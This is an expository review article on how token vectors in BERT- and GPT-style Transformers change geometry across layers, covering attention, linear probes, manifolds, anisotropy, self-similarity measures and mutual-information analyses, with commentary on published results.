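# How token representations change shape across the layers of BERT-style and GPT-style Transformers

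## Layers, token vectors and two meanings of manifold

A Transformer is a neural network that turns each word or word fragment in a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then updates those vectors in a series of layers. Nearly all large language models are Transformers. Much of the research into what the vectors contain has used two early designs from 2018, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT, and their descendants.

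The vectors that a model produces at a single layer for thousands of words form a cloud of points in a space of several hundred dimensions. The cloud changes shape from layer to layer. Nouns may move away from verbs, or all the points may concentrate in one narrow region. Researchers measure these changes to find out whether, and at what depth, the network separates words into linguistic categories that it wasn't given during its initial training.

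### One sentence, twelve layers

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) explains its training method with the sentence "my dog is hairy". We can use the same sentence to follow a text through the network.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words if the vocabulary contains them and fragments of words otherwise. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", while "my dog is hairy" becomes four tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a stored vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smaller BERT and in the first GPT. The stored vector for "dog" is the same in every sentence. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. BERT adds a third that indicates which of two text segments the token belongs to. The sum is the input embedding,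 or layer 0.

Each layer then does two things, in the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. The part that moves information between tokens is self-attention. From every token's vector the model computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update "dog", it takes the dot product of dog's query with each token's key (multiply matching coordinates, add up the results), divides by the square root of the key's length d, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. That conversion is the softmax function. The update for "dog" is the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once:

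Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 0.3 on "my", 0.4 on "dog" itself, 0.1 on "is" and 0.2 on "hairy". A fifth of the mixture would come from "hairy", so the vector for "dog" would begin to represent a hairy dog. The smaller BERT model runs twelve of these computations in parallel in every layer.

The feed-forward step then expands each vector separately to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. This step passes no information between tokens, so any information about "hairy" in the vector for "dog" came through attention.

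Both steps have a residual connection, which means the layer adds each step's output to that step's input and then rescales the sum. Each layer therefore modifies the vector instead of replacing it, and some information about the original word can remain in the last layer.

A token representation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. A model with twelve layers has thirteen of these vectors for each token, counting the input embedding, so the four tokens in "my dog is hairy" have 52. A real corpus yields millions, so researchers study a sample. Ruppik and colleagues (2025) drew 60,000 token vectors from 7,000 text sequences for one comparison in *Less is More*.

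### What the final vector has to predict

BERT and GPT share nearly all of this architecture. They differ in which other tokens each token can attend to and in what the final vector is used for.

GPT is an autoregressive model, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight zero. "Dog" can therefore draw on "my" and on itself, but not on "hairy". In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the network to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it, so the final vector at "dog" is used to predict "is". The model makes this prediction by taking the dot product of the final vector with every entry in the embedding table that supplied the input. The vector thus enters the network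 as the embedding of "dog" and should leave it with a large dot product with the embedding of "is".

BERT is a masked model whose tokens draw on context from both sides, which rules out ordinary next-word training. Over several layers, a word's identity could travel to its neighbours and back, and the network could copy the answer instead of predicting it. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by selecting 15% of token positions at random for prediction. They replaced the word with a special mask token at 80% of those positions ("my dog is MASK"), replaced it with a random word at 10% ("my dog is apple"), and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. In all three cases, the model has to predict the original word, "hairy", from the final vector at that position. The mixture reduces the mismatch between training and later use on ordinary text, where the mask token never appears. It also forces the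 network to maintain a context-based vector at every position, because any visible word might be false.

A visible token and a masked position thus start from different information. A visible "dog" begins with its identity fully specified and no information about its neighbours. If the mask token replaces "dog", the vector begins as the mask embedding plus the position and segment vectors, which are the same 768 numbers as if the missing word were "cat" or "house". Apart from what can be inferred from the position, everything about the missing word has to come from the context, layer by layer. At layer 0, the separation between words is therefore close to its lowest possible value for masked positions and close to its highest for visible tokens. In later layers of the same network, it could rise for masked positions and fall for visible tokens without contradiction.

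A geometric difference between BERT and GPT need not come from the direction of attention, because the models were also trained differently. Devlin and colleagues deliberately made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT, but they trained it on 3.3 billion words, while GPT was trained on 800 million. They also added a second training task, judging whether one passage followed another in the source text.

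### Distance, angle and separation

In a model whose vectors have only two numbers, two nouns might lie at (1, 1) and (4, 4), and two verbs at (1, −1) and (4, −4).

Ordinary straight-line distance puts the nouns √18, or about 4.2, apart. The noun at (1, 1) is only 2 away from the verb at (1, −1), so its nearest neighbour is a verb. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

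Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The two nouns score 1 even though they are far apart, while the noun at (1, 1) and its neighbouring verb score 0. A claim that some words are "close" therefore means little until one knows which measure was used.

Linear separability is a different property. Two groups are linearly separable if a straight line can put each group entirely on its own side. Here the horizontal axis separates the nouns from the verbs, even though the nouns form no tight cluster. In more dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, defined by a set of weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive for every noun vector x and negative for every verb vector. If we add a third noun at (2.5, −2.5), exactly halfway between the verbs, a curve could still separate the groups but a straight line could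 not, because any line that keeps both verbs on one side also keeps every point between them on that side.

Points are far easier to separate in hundreds of dimensions. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) builds on a counting formula which implies that 768 points in 768 dimensions, barring accidental alignments, are separable under any labelling, even a random one. Separating a small set of known points therefore proves nothing about language, so the test has to use either new points or a very large number of points.

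### Labels and linear probes

Whether a cloud of vectors separates also depends on how one colours the points. The experiments use these labels:

| Label | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | which word the token is | every "bank", in any sentence |
| Part of speech | grammatical class | "dog" is a noun, "chased" a verb |
| Open or closed word class | whether the class admits new words | open: nouns, verbs; closed: determiners, prepositions |
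| Named entity | the type of a name, often with its beginning and continuation marked | "New" begins a place name, "York" continues it |
| Semantic tag | the kind of meaning a word contributes in context | "concept", "implication" |
| CCG supertag | what a word combines with, and on which side, in combinatory categorial grammar | "chased" needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left |
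| Dependency depth | steps from the word up to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree | in "my dog chased a cat": "chased" 0, "dog" 1, "my" 2 |

Unlike the other labels, dependency depth is a number rather than a category. Words at depth 2 may have little else in common.

The usual tool for finding such labels in vectors is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. The probe learns a weight matrix W and constants b, and computes softmax(Wh + b) for each vector h. Researchers then test it on examples outside its training set. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses linear probes to find what can be extracted easily, rather than what a more powerful classifier could extract.

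Their results also show how much a probe can predict from the word alone. As a baseline they probed GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On part of speech in a standard news corpus, GloVe scored 90.5 out of 100, against 93.8 for the best layer of GPT and 97.0 for the best layer of the smaller BERT, so the word alone provides most of the information the probe needs. Context matters more for CCG supertags, where GloVe scored 71.6, GPT 82.7 and BERT 93.7. GPT's lower score than BERT's makes sense, since a supertag often depends on words to the right, which GPT can't see. On named entities GPT scored only 58.1 to BERT's 82.7, but GPT's training text was all lower case, which removes the capital letters that help identify names.

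*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several other possible explanations for a good score. The probe may have memorised which words carry which labels. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the real one scores. Linear probes tend to do better on this control than nonlinear ones. A harder problem is that a probe can find a property that the model never uses in its own predictions, so probing shows correlation, not causation.

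### Two meanings of manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does. Neural network researchers use the word for two largely unrelated things.

Chung and colleagues study how a population of neurons responds to an object. Each view of a dog, from a given angle and at a given size, produces one vector of responses, and the dog's manifold is the set of vectors from all such views. Distinguishing dogs from cats then means separating their manifolds. These manifolds need not be smooth, and the theory covers shapes defined by a finite number of data points. In a language model, a category manifold is the set of vectors at one layer that share a label, such as all occurrences of "bank" or all nouns. "Labelled point cloud" would be a plainer name, and recent papers come close to using it. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), for example,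 puts "point clouds" in brackets after the word manifold. Some neuroscientists want a stricter usage. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reserves "manifold" for cases with further evidence, such as a reproducible ring-shaped structure, and few linguistic categories have met that standard.

A data manifold is a surface on or near which all of a layer's vectors are hypothesized to lie, regardless of their labels. It has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The hypothesis can be tested because, on a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of points within a small radius r of any given point grows roughly as r to the power d. A plot of that number against r on logarithmic axes should therefore be roughly a straight line with slope d. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson,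 Dey and Chiang (2025) found significant breaks in that slope among the input embeddings of all four models they tested, GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia.

That result concerns layer 0. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that from layer 1 onward the vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface, citing estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of vectors locally. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an estimator returns a number whether or not a surface exists. Ruppik and colleagues found that the local estimate varies widely from token to token even at the last layer, which suggests a patchwork of surfaces more than a single one.

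Whether token vectors lie on a data manifold does not determine whether nouns can be separated from verbs. In the two-dimensional example, the verbs at (1, −1) and (4, −4) and the noun between them all lie on a one-dimensional data manifold, but no straight line can separate the noun from the verbs. Conversely, two shapeless clusters that are far apart are easy to separate, even though they do not form a low-dimensional manifold.

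### The hypothesis

The central hypothesis is that the vectors of each linguistic category, which form a category manifold, become easier to separate from those of other categories with depth. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) brought this hypothesis to Transformers from vision research, where the corresponding idea is that successive stages "untangle" objects.

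Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Layers cannot add information about the image, so the error fell because they rearranged the information already there. The analogy with language models is loose in two ways. ResNet-50 was trained on the same categories that the probes predicted, whereas BERT and GPT are pretrained without part-of-speech tags. Also, a single token's vector, unlike a whole layer, can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

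The hypothesis is almost certain to hold for word identity at masked positions, because BERT predicts the missing word from the final vector and can only do this well if the vectors for different missing words are separated by then. Part of speech is a better test because the training objective doesn't directly reward BERT for placing "hairy" near "tired", although working out that the missing word is an adjective does help predict it.

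Good evidence would be separability that keeps rising into the deep layers on occurrences the classifier was not trained on, and that exceeds what the word alone would allow. The rise should also be larger than in an untrained copy of the network, because Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% in a small digit-recognition network with random weights.

A fall with depth would count against the hypothesis, as would a rise that disappears when the comparison is limited to occurrences of the same word. A peak in the middle layers would only partly support it. Liu and colleagues had already found that the middle layers of Transformers tend to be the most transferable, meaning that their vectors are useful for the widest range of linguistic tasks.

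## How strongly context changes a word's vector: the 2019 comparison of BERT and GPT-2

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), published a year before Mamou and colleagues' test, addresses a simpler question about the same sets of vectors: how much do the vectors for a word such as "dog" differ between sentences? A model might use a few vectors for "dog", one per dictionary sense, or produce a new vector for every context. The vectors for "dog" at one layer form the simplest kind of category manifold. If context spreads them widely enough, the manifolds of different words could start to overlap.

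Ethayarajh compared the smaller BERT, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, and ELMo. ELMo is an older model that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and isn't a Transformer. The sentences came from the 2012 to 2016 SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks, contests in which systems rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Many of the same words appear in these sentences in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in a sentence about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five distinct contexts.

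### Self-similarity and its baseline

The main measure is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors. If the word w has vectors x₁ to xₙ at some layer, one for each of n contexts, then

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

If a layer's vectors didn't depend on context, it would score 1. The meaning of a lower score depends on the average cosine between random pairs of words. If that average is 0, a score of 0.95 means that context barely changes the word's vector. With an average of 0.99, the same score means that two occurrences of "dog" differ more than two unrelated words do on average, so context has a very strong effect.

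The second case is plausible because Transformer vectors tend to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly over all directions. This tendency is called anisotropy, and it is usually measured as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words. Ethayarajh estimated this average for each layer from a sample of 1,000 word vectors and subtracted it from the self-similarity.

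In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to close to 1 in layer 12. BERT's vectors also became more anisotropic with depth, although its last layer was less anisotropic than the one before. With the random-word average subtracted, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It fell furthest in GPT-2, where it was close to zero in the last layer.

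That last result follows partly from how the adjusted score is calculated. Self-similarity can't exceed 1, so with a baseline of b the adjusted score can't exceed 1 − b. In a layer where random words have an average similarity of 0.99, "dog" would score only 0.01 even if the model gave it the same vector in every sentence. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a correction that divides the adjusted score by 1 − b, so a raw similarity of 0.95 over a baseline of 0.90 becomes 0.5 instead of 0.05.

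Function words had some of the lowest self-similarities. In ELMo, the lowest were those of "and", "of", "the", "to" and the possessive "'s". None of these has many dictionary senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary more because it appears in varied contexts than because it has many meanings. This is a good argument against the idea that the models just choose among a few stored senses.

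### Words in the same sentence

A word's vectors could differ between contexts because each sentence pulls all its words towards a common point. To check, Ethayarajh compared each word in a sentence with s̄, the mean of the sentence's n vectors:

IntraSim(s) = (1 / n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ)

After subtracting the same baseline, this intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo. In BERT it mostly fell with depth but stayed above zero, and in GPT-2 it was near zero in most layers. Ethayarajh took this to mean that BERT uses the sentence to inform each word's vector without making the sentence's word vectors alike, and that in GPT-2 the vectors of words from the same sentence are no more similar than those of random words.

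I don't think the numbers support that much, because the baseline compares pairs of words while the measure compares each word with an average that includes it. For n vectors of equal length whose pairs have an average cosine of c, the measure equals √(c + (1 − c)/n). If the eight words of the panda dog sentence were exactly as similar to each other as random words, with c at 0.4, the measure would be 0.69, and subtracting 0.4 would leave 0.29. In BERT and ELMo the adjusted values were above 0.20 in all but one layer, so much of that could be an excess created by the calculation. The excess also shrinks as c rises, which would produce some of BERT's decline with depth. GPT-2 doesn't show this excess, perhaps because its vectors differ greatly in length and one very long vector can dominate the average.

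### The five per cent figure

The third measure asks how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. Stack the word's vectors as the rows of a matrix, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order. The maximum explainable variance is

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Maximum explainable variance is the share of the total squared length of a word's vectors, taken across contexts, that lies along the best single direction. Ethayarajh reported that, after subtracting a matching baseline, the average was under 5% in every layer of every model. Without the subtraction, it was still under 5% in BERT and ELMo, but about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

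These figures don't fit the formula. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every context, so a single direction captures everything and the formula gives 100%. GPT-2's figure is also too low. For vectors of equal length, the formula's result can't be smaller than the raw self-similarity, because the direction of the word's mean vector captures at least that share. GPT-2's raw self-similarity must be about 0.6 or more in layers 2 to 8, since even random words average 0.6 there.

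One possible explanation is that the software subtracted each word's mean before computing the share. The figure would then measure only how elongated the cloud of a word's vectors is around its centre. A tiny round cloud far from the origin would score near zero, even though one static vector would describe it almost perfectly.

Another result in the same paper suggests that a static vector retains a lot. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's vectors in BERT's layer 1 and used it as a static vector. On SimLex-999, a test of agreement with human ratings of word similarity, these vectors scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, which are both static systems. The vectors from BERT's layer 12 scored 0.233. Vectors from GPT-2's early and late layers both scored lower than GloVe's.

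### A cone around a few coordinates

Ethayarajh described the anisotropic vectors as occupying a narrow cone. Vectors in a narrow cone have high cosines with each other, but the vectors of two unrelated words can still differ in most of their 768 coordinates. For example, two vectors with 768 random entries of typical size 1 have a cosine near 0. Setting the same entry to 50 in both raises the cosine to about 2,500 / (2,500 + 767), or 0.77, even though the other 767 entries are still unrelated.

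Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that something like this happens in real models. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The values below show, for some of the layers, the share of the average cosine similarity that comes from the largest contributing coordinate.

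| Layer | GPT-2: average cosine | GPT-2: largest coordinate's share | BERT: average cosine | BERT: largest coordinate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 5% | 0.07 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 32% | 0.15 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 30% | 0.28 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 38% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.51 | 88% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.37 | 69% |

Three coordinates account for 97% of the average cosine similarity between word vectors in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions" and found that such dimensions also affect which words look similar. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones.

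The rogue dimensions affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity, though the gap is smaller in BERT. Setting them to zero in GPT-2's last layer hardly changed its predicted probabilities. Their values depend heavily on whether the token is a full stop or the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of first tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, so they form a separate cluster. Later researchers connected this cluster with attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean).

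Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five coordinates that contributed most to the cosine in each layer. The average cosine between random tokens was now never above 0.25, though this choice of coordinates made some drop inevitable. Self-similarity was now high in every layer of every model, including the last layer of GPT-2, where occurrences of the same word had previously looked no more alike than random words. Intra-sentence similarity now rose with depth in BERT as well as GPT-2, the opposite of what Ethayarajh had found for BERT.

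They also tried a gentler correction that keeps all the coordinates, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Afterward, similarities in the late layers agreed with human ratings of word similarity about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. The late layers had kept information about word meaning that the uncorrected cosine similarities did not reflect.

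Many newer models still have high average cosines, but not all do. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, list values from 0.86 to 0.99 for six representative models from five families. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared final-token vectors from different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.8 in Pythia but about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, with little change across the layers.

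### Clusters inside the cone

The average cosine is measured from the origin, so vectors that point in similar directions from there may still be well spread around their own centre. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that this happens in models such as BERT. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds among the vectors, and isotropy, an even spread over directions, when they measured around local centres. They identified the clusters by the vectors' positions, not by linguistic labels, so the clusters are category manifolds only if they happen to coincide with words or word classes.

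Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the local view with a measure that doesn't use cosines. For a unit vector u, they add up the exponentials of its dot products with all the word vectors:

F(u) = Σᵢ exp(u·wᵢ)

They compute F along each principal direction of the cloud and divide the smallest value by the largest. This ratio is close to 1 for a perfectly isotropic cloud.

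GPT-2 scored 0.015 at the input, about 10⁻²³ at layer 1 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ at layer 12. BERT stayed between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ throughout, with no steady trend. The GPT-2 scores are so small largely because the measure uses an exponential. A score of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ corresponds to a difference of about 400 in the exponent, which a single vector with a coordinate of 400 along one direction could cause. Unlike the cosine, the measure also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the size of the gap between GPT-2 and BERT means little.

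Rajaee and Pilehvar next divided the last-layer vectors into clusters and moved each cluster's mean to the origin. With 20 clusters, BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26, which supports Cai and colleagues, but GPT-2's remained below 10⁻⁴⁰, which contradicts them. The GPT-2 results probably conflict because Cai and colleagues relied on cosines. If a centred cluster is stretched along a line, with half its points far to the left and half far to the right, points on the same side have a cosine near 1 and points on opposite sides have a cosine near −1. The average is then about 0, as it would be for an isotropic cluster. Rajaee and Pilehvar's plots of GPT-2 show roughly this stretched shape.

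The directions in which a cluster is stretched can encode grammatical information. In the neighbourhoods of "the", "of" and punctuation marks, tokens from sentences with similar structure lay close together, and this became less common once Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the dominant directions. Some of the variation that Ethayarajh saw in function words is therefore probably information about syntax. Verbs also grouped by tense. In BERT, two occurrences of a verb with different meanings but the same tense were on average 14.2 apart, and two with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.9 apart. This small difference reversed when Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the dominant directions. Removing such directions to make the space more even may therefore also remove the grammatical information a researcher wants to study.

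### Does separating categories require anisotropy?

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue that a cloud of points can't be isotropic and have well-defined clusters at the same time. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which is high when a point is much closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. They measure isotropy with IsoScore, which is high when the variance is the same along every principal direction. Good clusters need small distances between points with the same label, but in their derivation isotropy needs large distances between all points, so the two goals conflict unless every point has its own label. They argue that linear classification also conflicts with isotropy, because the ideal arrangement for a linear classifier collapses each class to a single point.

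In four experiments, they adjusted word or sentence vectors directly to improve a linear classifier. Over 1,000 updates, the clusters sharpened and IsoScore fell, with rank correlations between the clustering score and IsoScore below −0.998. They acknowledge that the argument concerns ideal arrangements and doesn't yet cover deep classifiers with nonlinear steps.

Vectors can form tight clusters and still be isotropic. For example, four equally large, tight clusters centered at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are clearly separated, but their variance is the same in both directions, so they are isotropic by IsoScore's standard. Clustering does conflict with isotropy when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions. If all of BERT's vectors collapsed onto twelve points, one for each of twelve parts of speech, those points would span at most eleven of the 768 dimensions, and most directions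 would have no variance. But a vocabulary of thousands of words has enough points to use every dimension evenly, so a model could collapse each word's vectors to a point and still be isotropic.

A layer can be anisotropic without separating parts of speech, because one large coordinate shared by every token is enough to make the average cosine similarity high.

### Where anisotropy comes from

Holmström and colleagues list several proposed causes of anisotropy, including a shift common to all the vectors, how self-attention works, and Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's weights in training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that begins with word frequency.

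They tracked each token's input embedding across successive training snapshots and measured its distance from its average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of autoregressive models, this distance was smaller for frequent tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In the two sizes of EuroBERT, a masked model, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

Their theory assumes that, within a small neighbourhood, the vectors lie near a smooth curved surface. This is weaker than assuming one surface for the whole vocabulary, which the tests by Robinson and colleagues had already put in doubt. Over short distances, a curved surface departs only slightly from its tangent plane. A vector that moves a small distance t along the surface leaves the plane by an amount proportional to t², so a step of 0.1 takes it only about 0.01 off the plane. The training signal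 for a weight matrix is proportional to its input vectors, so weights for directions along the surface get updates about ten times larger than those for perpendicular directions. The network comes to rely on the directions along the surface, which strengthens the training signal there, and the variance concentrates in a few directions.

Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models of both types. They used early snapshots to find the main directions in which a token's vectors varied, as a stand-in for the tangent plane. They then calculated the ratio of the training signal in those directions to the signal in an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the last layer of the larger EuroBERT, the ratio was about 21 early in training and 1.6 late. Ratios were usually highest early, and removing the main directions usually made the training signal more isotropic than removing the perpendicular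 ones.

This result is partly arithmetic, because the training signal is a weighted sum of the input vectors and so tends to be large in the directions where those vectors vary most, whether or not they lie on a curved surface. The experiment supports the idea that training reinforces directions of high variance, but it is weak evidence that the vectors lie on such a surface. The theory also uses vectors measured from a local centre, so it explains why clouds of vectors become elongated better than it explains why they all sit far from the origin on the same side.

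Bernas and colleagues give two possible reasons for the weaker effect in EuroBERT. Its training hid half of the tokens, and its data was balanced across languages, which reduces the dominance of frequent tokens. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, so the weaker effect in EuroBERT may not explain why GPT-2 is more anisotropic than BERT.

### What falling self-similarity implies for category manifolds

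Self-similarity can fall without the manifolds of different words merging, even when the fall isn't an artefact of a few coordinates. Suppose every vector for "dog" has a first coordinate of 1, every vector for "cat" has a first coordinate of −1, and the remaining coordinates form a context part that points in random directions. If the context part has length 1, the self-similarity of "dog", which is the average cosine between two of its occurrences, is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If a later layer increases that length to 3, self-similarity drops to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, but the first coordinate still separates the two words perfectly. The manifolds would begin to merge only if context also spread the vectors along that coordinate.

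*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) checked this more directly by counting how many of a token's nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same word. The number of neighbours checked equalled the number of other occurrences of that word in the sample. In the early and middle layers, nearly all the neighbours were the same word. The proportion fell towards the last layers, but in the most varied samples it was still about a thousand times higher than chance. Context therefore spreads out a word's vectors through much of the network without mixing them with other words' vectors, though some mixing occurs in the last layers.

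Self-similarity is even less informative about parts of speech, because it only compares occurrences of the same word. The vectors for each noun could spread out while nouns as a group moved away from verbs.

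## What a vector keeps of its own word and gains of the predicted word

Falling self-similarity shows that context changes a word's vector, but not what information the vector loses or gains. It is also hard to tell why BERT's vectors differ from GPT-2's, because the two models have different training texts. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) avoided this problem by training their own models.

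### One architecture, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues used models with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. One learned to translate English into German, another to predict the next word from the words to its left, as GPT does, and another to restore missing words, as BERT does. They trained the models on the same English sentences, 5.8 million in the main experiment, starting from the same random weights. The findings held when they repeated the comparison with English–French data, training sets of other sizes and other random starting weights. They studied only the encoder of the translation model, the part that processes the English sentence.

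The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training task. Tokens in the left-to-right model attend only leftward, so the direction of attention changes along with the task. The masked model also trained for a million steps, whereas the others trained until they stopped improving.

Voita and colleagues started from the information bottleneck, the idea that a network trained to predict something should keep the information that helps with the prediction and discard the rest. In the left-to-right model, the final vector at "dog" in "my dog is hairy" serves only to predict "is", so the model can discard anything about "dog" that doesn't help. In the lower layers, later tokens also draw on the vector at "dog" through attention. The translation encoder doesn't predict a word from any single vector, so the theory gives less reason to expect its vectors to lose information about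 their own words.

### Mutual information

Their first measurement was the mutual information between a token's vector and its word, meaning how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the word. The formula needs discrete groups, but nearly every vector is different. Voita and colleagues therefore collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords (whole words and fragments) and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters of nearby points. For a word w and a cluster c,

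I(W; C) = Σ p(w, c) log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Suppose the sample contains only "dog" and "cat", equally often. If each cluster contains only one of the two words, the cluster determines the word and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every cluster is half "dog" and half "cat", the mutual information is 0.

In the left-to-right model, a vector's mutual information with the current word fell steadily with depth. It fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction.

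The masked model's curve comes from ordinary text, where the visible word is also the word the model should predict, so it can't show whether the vector regains information about its own word or gains a prediction that happens to match. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues looked at positions where a random word had replaced the original, as when "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is apple". Information about the visible word ("apple") fell with depth, while information about the original ("hairy") rose. The recovery on ordinary text therefore looks like a prediction.

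BERT-style training helps explain why a model would predict a word that is already visible. At the positions scored in training, about half of the visible words are random replacements, so a model that copied them would often be wrong.

Voita and colleagues had doubts about the estimate, because mutual information is hard to calculate from a finite sample of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Their 1,000 words and 10,000 clusters make 10 million possible pairs, twice the number of word occurrences in the sample. Some pairs are therefore missing only by chance, which makes clusters look more specific to particular words than they are. This inflates the estimate most where clusters really do mix words, so it would hide part of a loss of information rather than create a false one.

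The clustering itself could make information appear lost. If context affected the distances between vectors more than word identity did, as it could in the earlier example of "dog" and "cat", the clusters would group vectors by context instead of by word. The estimated mutual information would then fall even though the words remained linearly separable.

### Two checks on the estimate

To check the result without clusters, Voita and colleagues picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and took 1,000 occurrences of each. For every vector, they found the nearest neighbours in the same layer and counted how many shared a given property. When the property was word identity, they made the test harder by adding 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input embeddings. To score well, the vectors for "is" had to be closer to each other than to those for "are", "was"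 and "were". Neighbours picked at random would match only 10% of the time.

As before, the curve fell steadily in the left-to-right model, fell steadily but less in the translation encoder, and fell and then recovered in the masked model. This rules out the sparse table as the cause, but not the problem with distance, which affects nearest neighbours as much as clusters.

Canonical correlation analysis doesn't depend on distances. It takes the vectors for the same tokens from two layers, as matrices X and Y, and looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across tokens:

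ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b

It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the ones already found. The projection-weighted version averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the original vectors. A score of 1 means the two layers are linear transformations of each other, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

If a layer only rotated the cloud of vectors and stretched it along some directions, the score would stay at 1, even though cosine similarities could change greatly. Any categories that a hyperplane could separate before such a change would still be separable after it. A score below 1 means that the layer made some other kind of change, but it doesn't identify which kind.

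Voita and colleagues compared more than 100,000 token vectors at a time. The training task affected the vectors much more than the random starting weights. The translation and masked models were closer to each other than to the left-to-right model, perhaps because both use context from both sides and their tasks concern the word at the current position. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the layer before. The masked and left-to-right models showed no steady decline, which fits the idea that they first gather context and later turn it into a prediction. In the masked model, this later stage changed the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

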